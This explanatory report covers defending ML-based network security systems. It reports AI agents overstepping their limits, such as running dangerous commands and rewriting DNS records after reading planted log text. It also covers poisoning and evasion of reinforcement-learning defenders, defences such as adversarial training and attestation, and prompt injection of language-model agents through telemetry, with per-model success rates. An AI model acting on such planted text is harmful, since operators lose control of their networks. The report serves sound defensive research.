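In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues trained control policies to defend a simulated network of 10 machines against an attacker trying to steal a file. A policy could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. It received the most reward for trapping the attacker among the decoys and lost reward for disturbing healthy machines. Its inputs were counts of events such as logins, file transfers and failed requests.

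The best policy learned to let the theft happen in the decoy network when the attacker used only known techniques. The researchers then let the attacker mix in actions that ordinary users perform. With the same learning method and settings, the policy failed to learn a suitable defence, and the attacker stole the file most of the time. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) reports the same result, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The network was tiny, and some of the policies performed badly even without deception. The deception took place during training, so it mainly threatens policies that keep learning on a live network. The researchers didn't test a defence against it.

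The attacker modeled by Molina-Markham and colleagues never tampered directly with the policy's data. They argue that changing logs or traffic records would be unrealistic because encryption and similar measures can prevent it. This is reasonable for a company that runs all its own monitoring, but less convincing for O-RAN, where a third-party application may have legitimate permission to write to the data store.

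*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) found that an attacker could poison a network defender's training while seeing only part of the network. Its countermeasure applies the opposite of the change the attacker is likely to make. This reduced the damage but depends on guessing the attacker's method.

These attackers are already inside the network. Burbano, in *WIP*, also assumes that the attacker has partly compromised the defending agent itself. This unfinished work formally analyses how such an attacker could steer the defences, and aims to show which components most need protection. Assuming that the attacker is already inside leaves out how they got in, but it is a fair way to test a system that isolates routers, because such a system exists to deal with intruders who have already got in.

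### Knowing where the data came from

The most basic defence is data provenance, a protected record of which device or application produced each value and who has changed it since. For the branch classifier, devices could sign their readings, and the telemetry store could let each application write only its own results, so that an energy-saving application could not change login counts.

Signing and encryption take up bandwidth and time. Villa and colleagues cite a measurement in which encrypting the link between a radio controller and the equipment it controls added 57 bytes to every packet, as well as some delay. That would make a 100-byte control message 57% larger.

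Like a tamper-proof log, provenance can't detect false data from an authorised source such as a compromised router. But it does identify which records came from that router, so the operator can leave them out when retraining the model.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers include altered inputs with the correct labels among the training examples. Formally, they choose the model's settings θ to minimise

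E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L measures how wrong the answer is and y is the correct label. The model practises on the worst change that the developers can find within the limit.

Gajjar and colleagues tested adversarial training by adding 10,500 altered examples to 1,500 ordinary ones. The attacker of the interference xApp then had to make a change that was larger by 0.16 on their measure of average distance. Distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first with smoother boundaries between answers, raised it by only 0.05. The attack still overcame both defenses. The test favored adversarial training because the developers generated their examples with the same stand-in model that the attacker used, whereas a real operator wouldn't know which one to choose.

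Neither method slows down the finished model, which matters for xApps. But a model trained on small numerical changes may be no better prepared for an intruder who changes the order of their actions or closes a connection. For a branch classifier, recording realistic variations of an attack on a test network and training on them is probably more useful.

### A guarantee within a measured distance

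Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter an answer. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. The software estimates these probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

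R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. That may mean little for packets, for several reasons:

- One action can change many features. If extra packets shift 20 features by 0.1 each, the distance is √(20 × 0.01) = 0.45, which is already outside the guarantee.
- Some features are categories. If the software records the protocol as a pair of yes-or-no values, switching from one protocol to another is a distance of √2, or 1.41, although it may cost the attacker nothing.
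- The distance depends on scaling. If 1 stands for 100 new connections an hour, then 0.32 is 32 connections. If 1 stands for 1,000, it is 320.
- Noise can produce impossible inputs, such as half a login, and the classifier has to give sensible answers to them.

The guarantee also does not mean the answer is correct. If the classifier already misses an intruder, smoothing can certify that it will continue to do so.

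Smoothing also takes time. If each classification takes 0.1 milliseconds, classifying 1,000 noisy copies takes 100 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for the branch router, but the fastest xApps have to act within 10 milliseconds. Gajjar and colleagues did not test smoothing and chose defences that add no computation at decision time.

### Voting, and what it costs in energy

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. One version protects against poisoning by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each part and taking a majority vote. Each example goes into only one part, so one poisoned example can corrupt at most one vote. If 15 models vote 12 to 3, an attacker must change five votes to reverse the result, because changing four still leaves it at 8 to 7.

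Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, tested this method and measured its energy use. They were interested in O-RAN but used a standard set of 60,000 small pictures instead of network data. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80% however much of the data they poisoned. The attack misdirected fewer than 1% of the targeted pictures when they poisoned up to 15% of the data, but 28% at 40%.

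The voting guarantee can't explain these results. Even the lowest poisoning rate in the experiment, 5% of the 50,000 training pictures, would alter 2,500 pictures, enough to put some in all 15 parts. The researchers observed this protection against one attack, with no guarantee behind it, and a different attack might do better.

More parts would strengthen the guarantee but leave each model with less data to learn from. With 500 parts, accuracy fell to about 50%, and energy use was over 200 watt-hours (more than 10%) higher than with 15 parts. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use. Losada and colleagues did not report the energy use of an undefended model, so their results don't show how much energy the defence adds in total.

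For one model, the extra energy is modest. An operator that retrained every day would use about 73 kilowatt-hours more a year, as much as a 100-watt device uses in a month. The total would be substantial if every radio site trained its own ensemble. The loss of accuracy seems much more serious, since it affects the network every day, whether or not anyone attacks. An ensemble also has to run all its models for each decision, and Losada and colleagues warn that few defences are quick enough for O-RAN's time limits.

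### Drift monitoring and fixed rules

Drift monitoring compares current inputs or decisions with an earlier reference and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It might catch a sudden shift in the telemetry store or a model that stops flagging anything after an update. Gajjar and colleagues recommend monitoring the shared data and each application's behaviour for drift, but they leave testing to future work.

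A monitor that compares each week's traffic with the previous week's can miss an intruder whose traffic grows slowly. If the monitor allows 5% growth a week and the intruder's traffic grows by 2%, it will never raise an alarm, although after a year the traffic will be 2.8 times its original level. Comparing with a fixed reference from a trusted period would reveal the growth. It would also raise an alarm when a branch hires ten people or opens a second shop floor, so somebody has to review the alarms and update the reference.

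When the monitor finds a problem, the operator can fall back on fixed rules. For the power-saving rApp, a rule could forbid switching off a cell while its neighbours are busy. This rule would have prevented the sudden loss of capacity in the emulator whatever the model decided, but only if its load data came from a source the attacker couldn't alter. With the same falsified data, it would have allowed the shutdown.

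Fixed rules usually perform worse than the model they replace, as they did in Ghanem's factory simulation. An attacker might therefore trigger the fallback to fixed rules on purpose.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a safeguard for language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance, passes suspicious cases to a person. An attacker who can't change a decision may still stop the agent from doing useful work by triggering these reviews, and *ConfGuard* treats this as an attack in its own right. If an attacker triggered 50 reviews a night at an operator's branches, and each took five minutes, the engineer on call would lose more than four hours.

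### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may work only because the attacker in the test didn't know about it. Losada and colleagues cite an earlier O-RAN experiment in which distillation kept accuracy above 90% under attack. Distillation barely helped in the black-box study, which used different attacks. The results don't contradict each other, but an operator that had read only the earlier study would have been overconfident in distillation.

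*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tested a defence that detects altered observations and tries to restore them before the control policy acts. The researchers first used attacks that didn't take the defence into account, then ran a stricter test with attackers trained with access to both the detector and the restoring program. This attack is harder because it must fool the detector and the policy at once. The tests covered general control tasks, not networks. *ConfGuard* was also tested against an attacker who knew its thresholds and optimised against them.

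The O-RAN tests of adversarial training and distillation did not meet this standard. The attacker imitated the victim's decisions, but the researchers didn't report an attack designed around either defence. The voting experiment used an existing poisoning attack that was not adapted to the vote. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most defences are supported by experiments rather than proofs and may fail against new techniques.

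An operator could run the missing test itself by giving testers the classifier's thresholds, drift limits and fallback rules, and letting them launch attacks from a branch router on a test network. The operator would then count both the intrusions the classifier misses and the false isolations the testers cause.

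## How can false telemetry mislead language-model agents, and what protects them?

A classifier usually receives failed logins as a number, but a language-model agent may read the full log entries, including the usernames people typed. Anyone who can reach a login page can enter any text as a username, so an outsider without an account can write text that the agent may read.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input data that the model treats as an instruction or as trusted fact. Telemetry is especially exposed because security logs record what strangers did, and the web requests, domain names, email headers and usernames in them contain text that the sender chose. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers are right to record this text faithfully, but that doing so carries an attacker's words to every program that reads the log. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*,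 Pandey and Bhujang (2026) add that a single request can contain both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The model receives evidence and hostile input as plain text through the same channel.

An adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) says the problem extends beyond logs to error trackers, fraud alerts, support tickets, phishing mailboxes and suppliers' bulletins. An agent investigating the branch router might read several of these, and false text in them could lead it to conclude that an intruder's traffic is harmless or that a healthy branch should be cut off.

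*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) proposes that language models read raw logs from mobile networks, diagnose faults and reroute traffic. It also calls for research on prompt injection.

### An outsider with no special access

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether false telemetry can mislead language-model agents. The attacker could use only the public side of an online service and knew nothing about the agent or its model, whereas earlier work on misleading machine-learning network defenders assumed an attacker already inside the network.

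The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents managed three realistic test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The attacker wanted the agent to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

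The agent chose the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 97% for the social network and 82% for the hotel site. On the hotel site, outsiders' text reached the telemetry only as part of web addresses, and the encoding garbled it. The attack succeeded least often against the pairing of Flash with GPT-4.1, at 82.2%. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors.

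Well-known prompt-injection phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, never worked, even against the easiest target. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of those runs. The successful text contained a plausible but false diagnosis with a matching remedy, and the agent accepted it because its task was to find a remedy.

This also explains why general filters failed. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, which look for signs of prompt injection, flagged none of the false diagnoses. A third filter, DataSentinel, caught 15%. None of the three flagged harmless text, so their failure would have been easy to overlook in normal use.

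### Summaries are easier to distort than labels

Pandey and Bhujang studied a model that only advises analysts and can't run commands. They tested every combination of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks, which gave 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs in each. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, averaged across the four kinds.

| Defence | Classifying an event | Summarising it | Recommending a response | All tasks |
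|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields labelled as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The average across the four kinds of text makes the strongest defence look better than it would be against an attacker who had tried a few of them, because two kinds almost never worked. Under that defence, the most effective kind still succeeded in 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

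Summaries are vulnerable because the model selects what to leave out. An engineer woken at night will probably read the summary first. Without defences, text that imitated the structure of a log distorted 96% of summaries. Most of these omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Few explicitly labelled the event benign, so software that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all the distorted summaries.

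The experiment used invented logs and one small model from 2024, GPT-4o-mini. Results of this kind also date quickly. A simulated analyst that the researchers built from earlier studies predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the real model followed none of those orders.

### Has the weakness shrunk?

The best newer models resist planted text much better, but models differ greatly. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands and told them they could investigate and fix problems. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged.

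| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
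| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column helps interpret the others. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often without an attack, so much of its 15.6% may be unrelated to planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own, and only when the logs contained an attack. Recognising an attack didn't guarantee a safe response. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the suspicious part of a planted command and ran the rest.

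A result of zero in one test may not hold in another. In August 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack in which a firewall blocks a hostile request but records its text, and an agent reviewing the log then acts on that text. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how the agent rewrites the company's DNS records, which lets the attacker redirect web traffic and email. Tenet says Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the coding agent Claude Code, followed the planted text in nine of ten attempts, according to Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026). Ten attempts is a small sample, and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* notes that Tenet's business is protecting companies from rogue agents. The text, the tools and the measure of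 success also differed from Shah's, and any of these differences could change the result.

Tests outside network operations also show wide differences:

- He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. All 13 were vulnerable, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
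- In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6.
- *INFUSE* (2026) found an average of 19.6% and no steady improvement with newer or more capable models. GPT-5 was at 26.3%, GPT-5.4 at 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano at 8.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also at 8.4%, but the share of its tasks that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

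Even a low success rate is a concern when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated failures might alert the operator.

Evidence on network operations comes from weaker models. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages from simulated network incidents. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Attacks that gave obvious orders succeeded 67.5% of the time, while those that made plausible claims of approval or urgency succeeded 97.5% of the time. Small open models can also differ sharply from one another. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) found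 that one of three models acted in 156 of 165 runs on text planted in a software test report.

Crude commands planted in telemetry are much less effective than they used to be, and some models now resist most attacks. But there appears to be no public test in which a leading model from late 2026 reads hostile telemetry while it has authority over a network. Until there is one, operators should assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model.

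### Comparing the defences

Shayoni and colleagues tested several defences against the same 240 attacks, 80 for each model. They also tested some of the defences on legitimate changes, to check whether they blocked those too.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes that still went through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning that outside text is untrusted | 25.6% | 100% |
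| Warning repeated after the text | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Markers around the outside text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model, without the text | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against a trusted approval record | 0% | 100% |

The defences that rely on a model's judgement worked much better with some models than with others. With the second check, Llama 3.1 8B took no unsafe actions, but Qwen2.5 7B took them in 28.75% of attacks. An operator that changes its model would have to retest such a defence.

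### Removing the text that outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield, which sanitises telemetry before the agent reads it.

1. Before the agent goes into service, the operator enters a harmless, unique marker wherever the public can enter data, then searches the telemetry for it. This shows which fields outsiders can write to.
2. Software creates a template for each type of log entry that contains such a field.
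3. During operation, a program uses the templates to find these fields and replaces their contents with a neutral label, such as "User 12".

The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 50 times. Engineers can still read the original log.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To measure the shield's effect on normal work, they gave an agent 12 faults to handle, three times each. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time without the shield, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm from adding it.

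The shield protects only the fields that the operator found. It can miss a rarely used input or a log entry with no regular structure, and it doesn't help if an attacker can corrupt the agent's other sources. Unlike most outsiders, the operator can inspect the application's code, which makes the fields easier to find.

The approach may suit fault repair better than security. Text typed by customers seldom explains why a server crashed, but the text of a hostile request may be the best evidence of an attack. An operator could have a separate, fixed program read the original text and pass the agent only a result, such as "matches known attack pattern 17". The operator could leave timestamps and numerical addresses in place, since nobody can write a false diagnosis in them.

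### Marking where text came from

Marking keeps the evidence but labels the untrusted parts for the model. In the tests above, this helped, but marked text still sometimes misled models.

A stronger version keeps the labels in software outside the model. When a query returns, the software records the result's source, and fixed rules prevent untrusted text from authorising an action. Shah and Kathrotia warn that the software must not take the label from the text itself. In one study they cite, a single planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a query the software had actually issued closed this gap.

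An agent also has to keep labels when it condenses its notes. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. In 48 of them, the agent's memory kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how the claim could be used. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. But if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one hostile log line makes the whole summary untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

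### Cross-checking independent signals

An outside attacker can usually write to some telemetry sources but not all. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* models an attacker who can drop, delay, replay or insert data in only some telemetry streams. The remaining streams may then contradict the false ones. Bilal and colleagues include compromised evidence in their threat model for network agents and call for independently enforced safeguards. Comparing telemetry streams could be one such safeguard.

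Suppose the branch router's log lists a large transfer as a scheduled backup. A program could look up the backup schedule and check the destination against traffic counters at head office, which the router doesn't control. A support ticket that quotes the same log entry would not count as a second source.

Giving the agent more data isn't enough by itself. In Pasquini and colleagues' worked example, the agent read performance measurements and request traces as well as logs, and still accepted the false diagnosis. A fixed program that compares these sources and requires them to agree before any action would be safer, but none of these experiments measured how many attacks it would stop.

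### Limiting what the agent can do

The approval check in the network tests allowed a configuration change only if a trusted record showed that somebody had approved that exact change on that device, and that the maintenance window was open. The check ignored claims of approval in tickets or logs. None of the 240 attacks caused an unsafe action, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

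The zero follows largely from the design, because the attackers could not alter the approval records. It is still useful because the check kept working however badly the model judged. Emergency isolation is harder to fit into this scheme because nobody files a change request before an intrusion. For those cases, the trusted record could be a containment rule that an engineer approved in advance.

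Other designs separate the same jobs. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) uses one program to screen the model's input and another to check the actions it proposes. Cloudflare (2026) uses ordinary code to gather evidence for its security agents, which send their recommendations to human analysts. The simplest limit is to give an agent no power to change anything. Shah found that most models ran no planted commands when told not to carry out fixes, but Llama 3.3 still ran them in 30% of trials, which removing the tools would have prevented.

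Limiting an agent's actions does not stop false telemetry from misleading its conclusions. *PocketAgents* (2026) has a program check each agent's report before acting on it, but acknowledges that a crafted log line could still lead the agent to the wrong finding. An intruder in the branch router may want the agent to report "harmless", because a check like the governor described earlier would then have no action to block. Pandey and Bhujang therefore suggest that a model should be able to recommend inaction only with explicit evidence that software can verify.

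### When the false remedy looks ordinary

A person who must approve each change can catch a strange one, such as a command to erase every router, but Pasquini and colleagues designed their false remedies to resemble routine maintenance. Engineers often install updates and return to earlier versions, so a reviewer has little reason to suspect a command to do either. The mistake is in the diagnosis, and the reviewer's only information about the diagnosis may come from the agent.

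The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing, often by looking up true details, such as the exact version of the server software, and adding them to the explanation. An outsider would not normally know these details, so a reviewer could reasonably take them as a sign that the agent had investigated properly. Automation bias would make reviewers even more likely to trust the diagnosis. The researchers did not test whether people approved the remedies, so the size of this effect is unknown.

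Approval would help more if the reviewer could see the evidence for the diagnosis. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any finding that an event is harmless. For the branch router, software could trace each cited field to its source and show the engineer that the only support for "scheduled backup" is text somebody typed into a login form.

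## How are a compromised device and a compromised model restored?

If an intruder does control the branch router, isolating it only stops the damage from spreading. Engineers still have to remove the intruder and get the branch working again. If the attacker has also tampered with the model, the operator must repair it and find out which of its earlier decisions were wrong.

The table lists the steps that take the router from suspected compromise to normal service. The technical steps are based on published standards, but the division of authority is a design suggestion.

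| Step | What happens | Who or what authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | The classifier flags the router, and a program looks for evidence from another source | The operator's alert rules |
| Containment | Software at the head-office end blocks everything except repair traffic and emergency calls | The engineer on call, or a rule that an engineer approved in advance |
| Evidence capture | An engineer copies the router's memory, firmware, configuration and logs | The engineer leading the response |
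| Attestation | A separate server checks which software the router started, now and again after reinstallation | Automatic, but a failure after reinstallation stops the process |
| Reinstallation | The router installs a clean image from protected storage | The engineer leading the response, provided the manufacturer's signature is valid |
| New credentials | Staff revoke the router's old keys and passwords and prepare new ones | Whoever manages access to the network |
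| Re-enrolment | The router proves its identity and joins the network again | The enrolment server, using the operator's list of expected devices |
| Configuration restore | An engineer loads a reviewed configuration | A second engineer |
| Supervised return | Services come back in stages | The engineer leading the response, not the model that raised the flag |

Engineers should copy the evidence from a compromised router before anyone restarts it. The telecom company Lumen (2024) analysed router malware called Chalubo that deleted its own files from storage and ran only in memory, so a restart would have destroyed most traces of it.

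### Protect, detect and recover

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device's hardware and loads its operating system. An intruder who changes it can survive a reinstallation of everything above it, or stop the device from starting at all. NIST's guidelines on firmware, Special Publication 800-193, appeared in final form in 2018. In its announcement, NIST gives them three aims: protecting against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering securely. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft, explains the scheme:

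- *Protection* keeps the firmware and its critical settings intact, mainly by accepting only updates with a valid digital signature.
- *Detection* finds corrupted code or settings before the device uses them.
- *Recovery* restores an authentic version, either automatically or when an authorised person demands it.

Under the draft, a successful attack on the running firmware must not be enough to disable the detector or make the device unrecoverable. The clean image should therefore be protected separately, for example by storing it on a second memory chip. If the branch router kept its only spare copy where the running firmware could overwrite it, the intruder could corrupt that copy before it was needed for recovery.

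The manufacturer's signature shows that an image is authentic, but the owner decides whether the router may install it. The signature alone is not enough because an old version with a known weakness also has a valid one. Under the draft, devices should be able to refuse an unauthorised return to such a version.

Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits thousands of devices, but manual recovery gives an engineer time to save the attacked firmware, which reinstallation could overwrite. Regenscheid also warns that the recovery policy might specify the same firmware version that the attacker broke into. The device would then reinstall the weakness, and the attacker would break in again after each recovery.

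The guidelines cover firmware and the settings a device needs to start and recover. They generally exclude general-purpose operating systems, so an operator needs separate clean copies of the router's operating system and its network configuration.

### Why the router's own report is not enough

An intruder who still controls a repaired router's operating system can make it report the right software version, so an operator cannot rely on the router's own report. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. They address it with remote attestation, in which a device sends signed evidence of its software to a separate system that checks the evidence.

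*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) divides attestation among three roles. The *attester* produces the evidence, the *verifier* evaluates it, and the *relying party* acts on the result. For the branch, the attester would be the router, the verifier would be a server at head office, and the relying party would be the controller that decides whether to reconnect the router.

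The evidence depends on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected chip that holds signing keys. As the router starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it. The TPM combines each hash m with the value already in one of its registers:

P_new = H(P_old || m)

The register is built the same way as a hash chain. Software that runs later can add to it but can't restore an earlier value without a restart. The verifier then examines the result.

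1. The verifier sends the router a new random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The router returns the signed values and a log of everything it measured.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the age of the response, and recalculates the register values from the log.
5. It compares the hashes in the log with reference values, which usually come from the manufacturer.

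The IETF, which published the procedure, advises against trusting a device that fails any of these checks. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old response. To stop an intruder from passing on a fresh response from a healthy router, the manufacturer issues certificates that tie the router's identity key and attestation key to the same serial number. This protection can fail if somebody moves the chip into a counterfeit device, so a router in an unlocked cupboard is still at risk.

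Large routers contain several cards that start separately, so one healthy card doesn't make the whole router trustworthy. Birkholz and colleagues therefore have the main card collect evidence from the others.

They also describe a remedy for malware that prevents a device from restarting and so blocks its repair. A timer in protected hardware forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. If the verifier at head office failed, every router that relied on it might restart at once. An operator could reduce that risk by running several verifiers and giving routers different time limits.

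### What attestation misses

A router can pass attestation while an intruder still has access to it. Suppose the intruder used a stolen password to create an account called "backup-svc" and to permit logins from an outside address. The router stored both settings in the normal way, and a nightly job copied them into the operator's records. If the verifier takes its reference values from those records, the malicious configuration will match them. A verifier that checks only the software won't examine the settings at all.

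Malware that arrives after start-up and stays in memory might not change any measurement, which leaves another gap. Fedorkow and colleagues aim to show that software and configuration were authentic when the device started, and they leave continuous checks of running memory to other researchers. Linux can also measure each program as it launches, which would help, but an attacker who takes over a program already running could still escape notice.

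A known, untampered software package may still be wrong for the router or contain an undiscovered flaw. The IETF document leaves the choice of package to the owner. The first code to run needs separate protection because no earlier code exists to measure it.

ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); ZSM security aspects* (2024) requires the management system to be able to reassess its trust in a component after any change and to trigger the repair or quarantine of a compromised management function, but it makes remote attestation optional. An operator buying a system that conforms to the specification should therefore ask whether it includes attestation.

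### New credentials and re-enrolment

After reinstallation, the intruder may still know every password and key that the old software could read. The operator should revoke the router's network certificate and replace its administrator passwords, the keys for its encrypted link to head office and the passwords it uses with neighbouring routers. If all 5,000 routers share one monitoring password, the operator has to change it on all of them. The operator should send new secrets to the branch router only after the clean software is running, or the intruder could read them too.

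Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, specify how a new or factory-reset device can join a network without anyone configuring it by hand:

1. The router finds the network's enrolment server, called the registrar, and presents a certificate that the manufacturer installed at the factory.
2. The registrar checks the router's identity and decides whether to admit it.
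3. The registrar obtains a voucher from the manufacturer, a signed statement of which registrar the router should trust.
4. The router checks the voucher and stores the network's own root certificate.
5. The router can then request a new local certificate.

The voucher keeps the router from joining an attacker's network by mistake, but it is harder to protect the network from a compromised router. Pritikin and colleagues want the registrar to consider whether a device may have been compromised. The factory certificate is poor evidence of this, because a compromised router keeps the same certificate. An operator should therefore require a successful attestation before enrolment.

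The manufacturer also keeps an anonymised log of each device's previous owners. An unexpected entry could show that the router had joined somebody else's network, but an intruder who used the existing configuration would leave no entry.

Enrolling a device can take minutes. At five minutes each, enrolling 5,000 routers would take 417 hours one at a time, or a little over eight hours in groups of 50. Enrolling them all at once could overload the registrar, much as AWS's servers overwhelmed the system that was trying to reconnect them.

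### Choosing a configuration to restore

Engineers usually restore the last saved configuration because it includes the latest legitimate changes. After an intrusion, it is also the copy most likely to include the intruder's changes. If the intruder entered on 3 March and the classifier flagged the router on 12 March, every nightly backup between those dates could contain the intruder's "backup-svc" account.

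Regenscheid's draft lets a device treat its critical settings as "known good" once it has restarted successfully with them. This is a reasonable test for accidental damage, but it can miss an intrusion, because a router can still restart successfully after an attacker has added an account. The draft's example recovery sequence begins with the last known good state, then tries an older copy, a remote copy and finally the factory settings. After an intrusion, it would be safer to begin with the factory settings and add only the settings that somebody can justify.

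For the branch, an engineer could compare the backup from 2 March with the configuration from 12 March. Suppose there are nine differences, and seven match approved changes. The engineer restores those seven and keeps a record of the other two, the account and the outside address, as evidence. The list of approved changes has to come from a system the intruder could not edit. The date of the break-in is only an estimate, so the engineer should also check the 2 March backup against the operator's standard design for a branch.

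Restoration is much easier with preparation. In its backup guide for industrial equipment, which includes switches and firewalls, NIST tells operators to identify in advance the firmware, configuration files, licence keys and spare parts they would need.

The operator can then return the branch to service in stages, for example payment terminals first, telephones next and staff computers last. The operator should monitor the traffic from head-office equipment, since the router's own counters may still be wrong. Ten minutes without suspicious traffic would be weak evidence that the recovery worked, because Chalubo's first stage waited 30 minutes after reaching its controller before making contact again.

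### Two attacks on thousands of devices

Chalubo was part of one of the largest known attacks on home and small-office routers. From 25 to 27 October 2023, customers of one US internet provider found their routers showing a steady red light. A factory reset did not help, and the provider told customers they needed new units. About 49% of the modems on the provider's network disappeared from public internet scans.

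The number of destroyed routers is uncertain. The Hacker News (2024) reported Lumen's original estimate of more than 600,000, across two ActionTec models and one Sagemcom model. Lumen later changed this to "hundreds of thousands" and concluded that the attack mainly hit the ActionTec models. It suspected that other models had disappeared from the scans because the provider was trying to limit the damage. Lumen measured a drop of about 179,000 addresses with ActionTec devices, but it compared only 27 and 28 October, so it may have missed earlier losses. The researchers never recovered the destructive program, but they inferred that it had corrupted the firmware because the routers had to be replaced.

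At that scale, the supply of routers and technicians limits the speed of recovery. If our operator had to replace all 5,000 branch routers and each technician could replace four a day, 25 technicians would need 50 working days. A protected recovery image could avoid most of those visits, unless the attack had damaged the hardware or the recovery program.

The attack on the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, shows how an attacker can use a network's management software to disable its devices. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the attacker entered through a misconfigured remote-access system, reached the trusted management network, and sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory and cut them off from the network. *Defending KA-SAT*, DEF CON's summary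 of a talk by Viasat, reports that thousands of users in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service.

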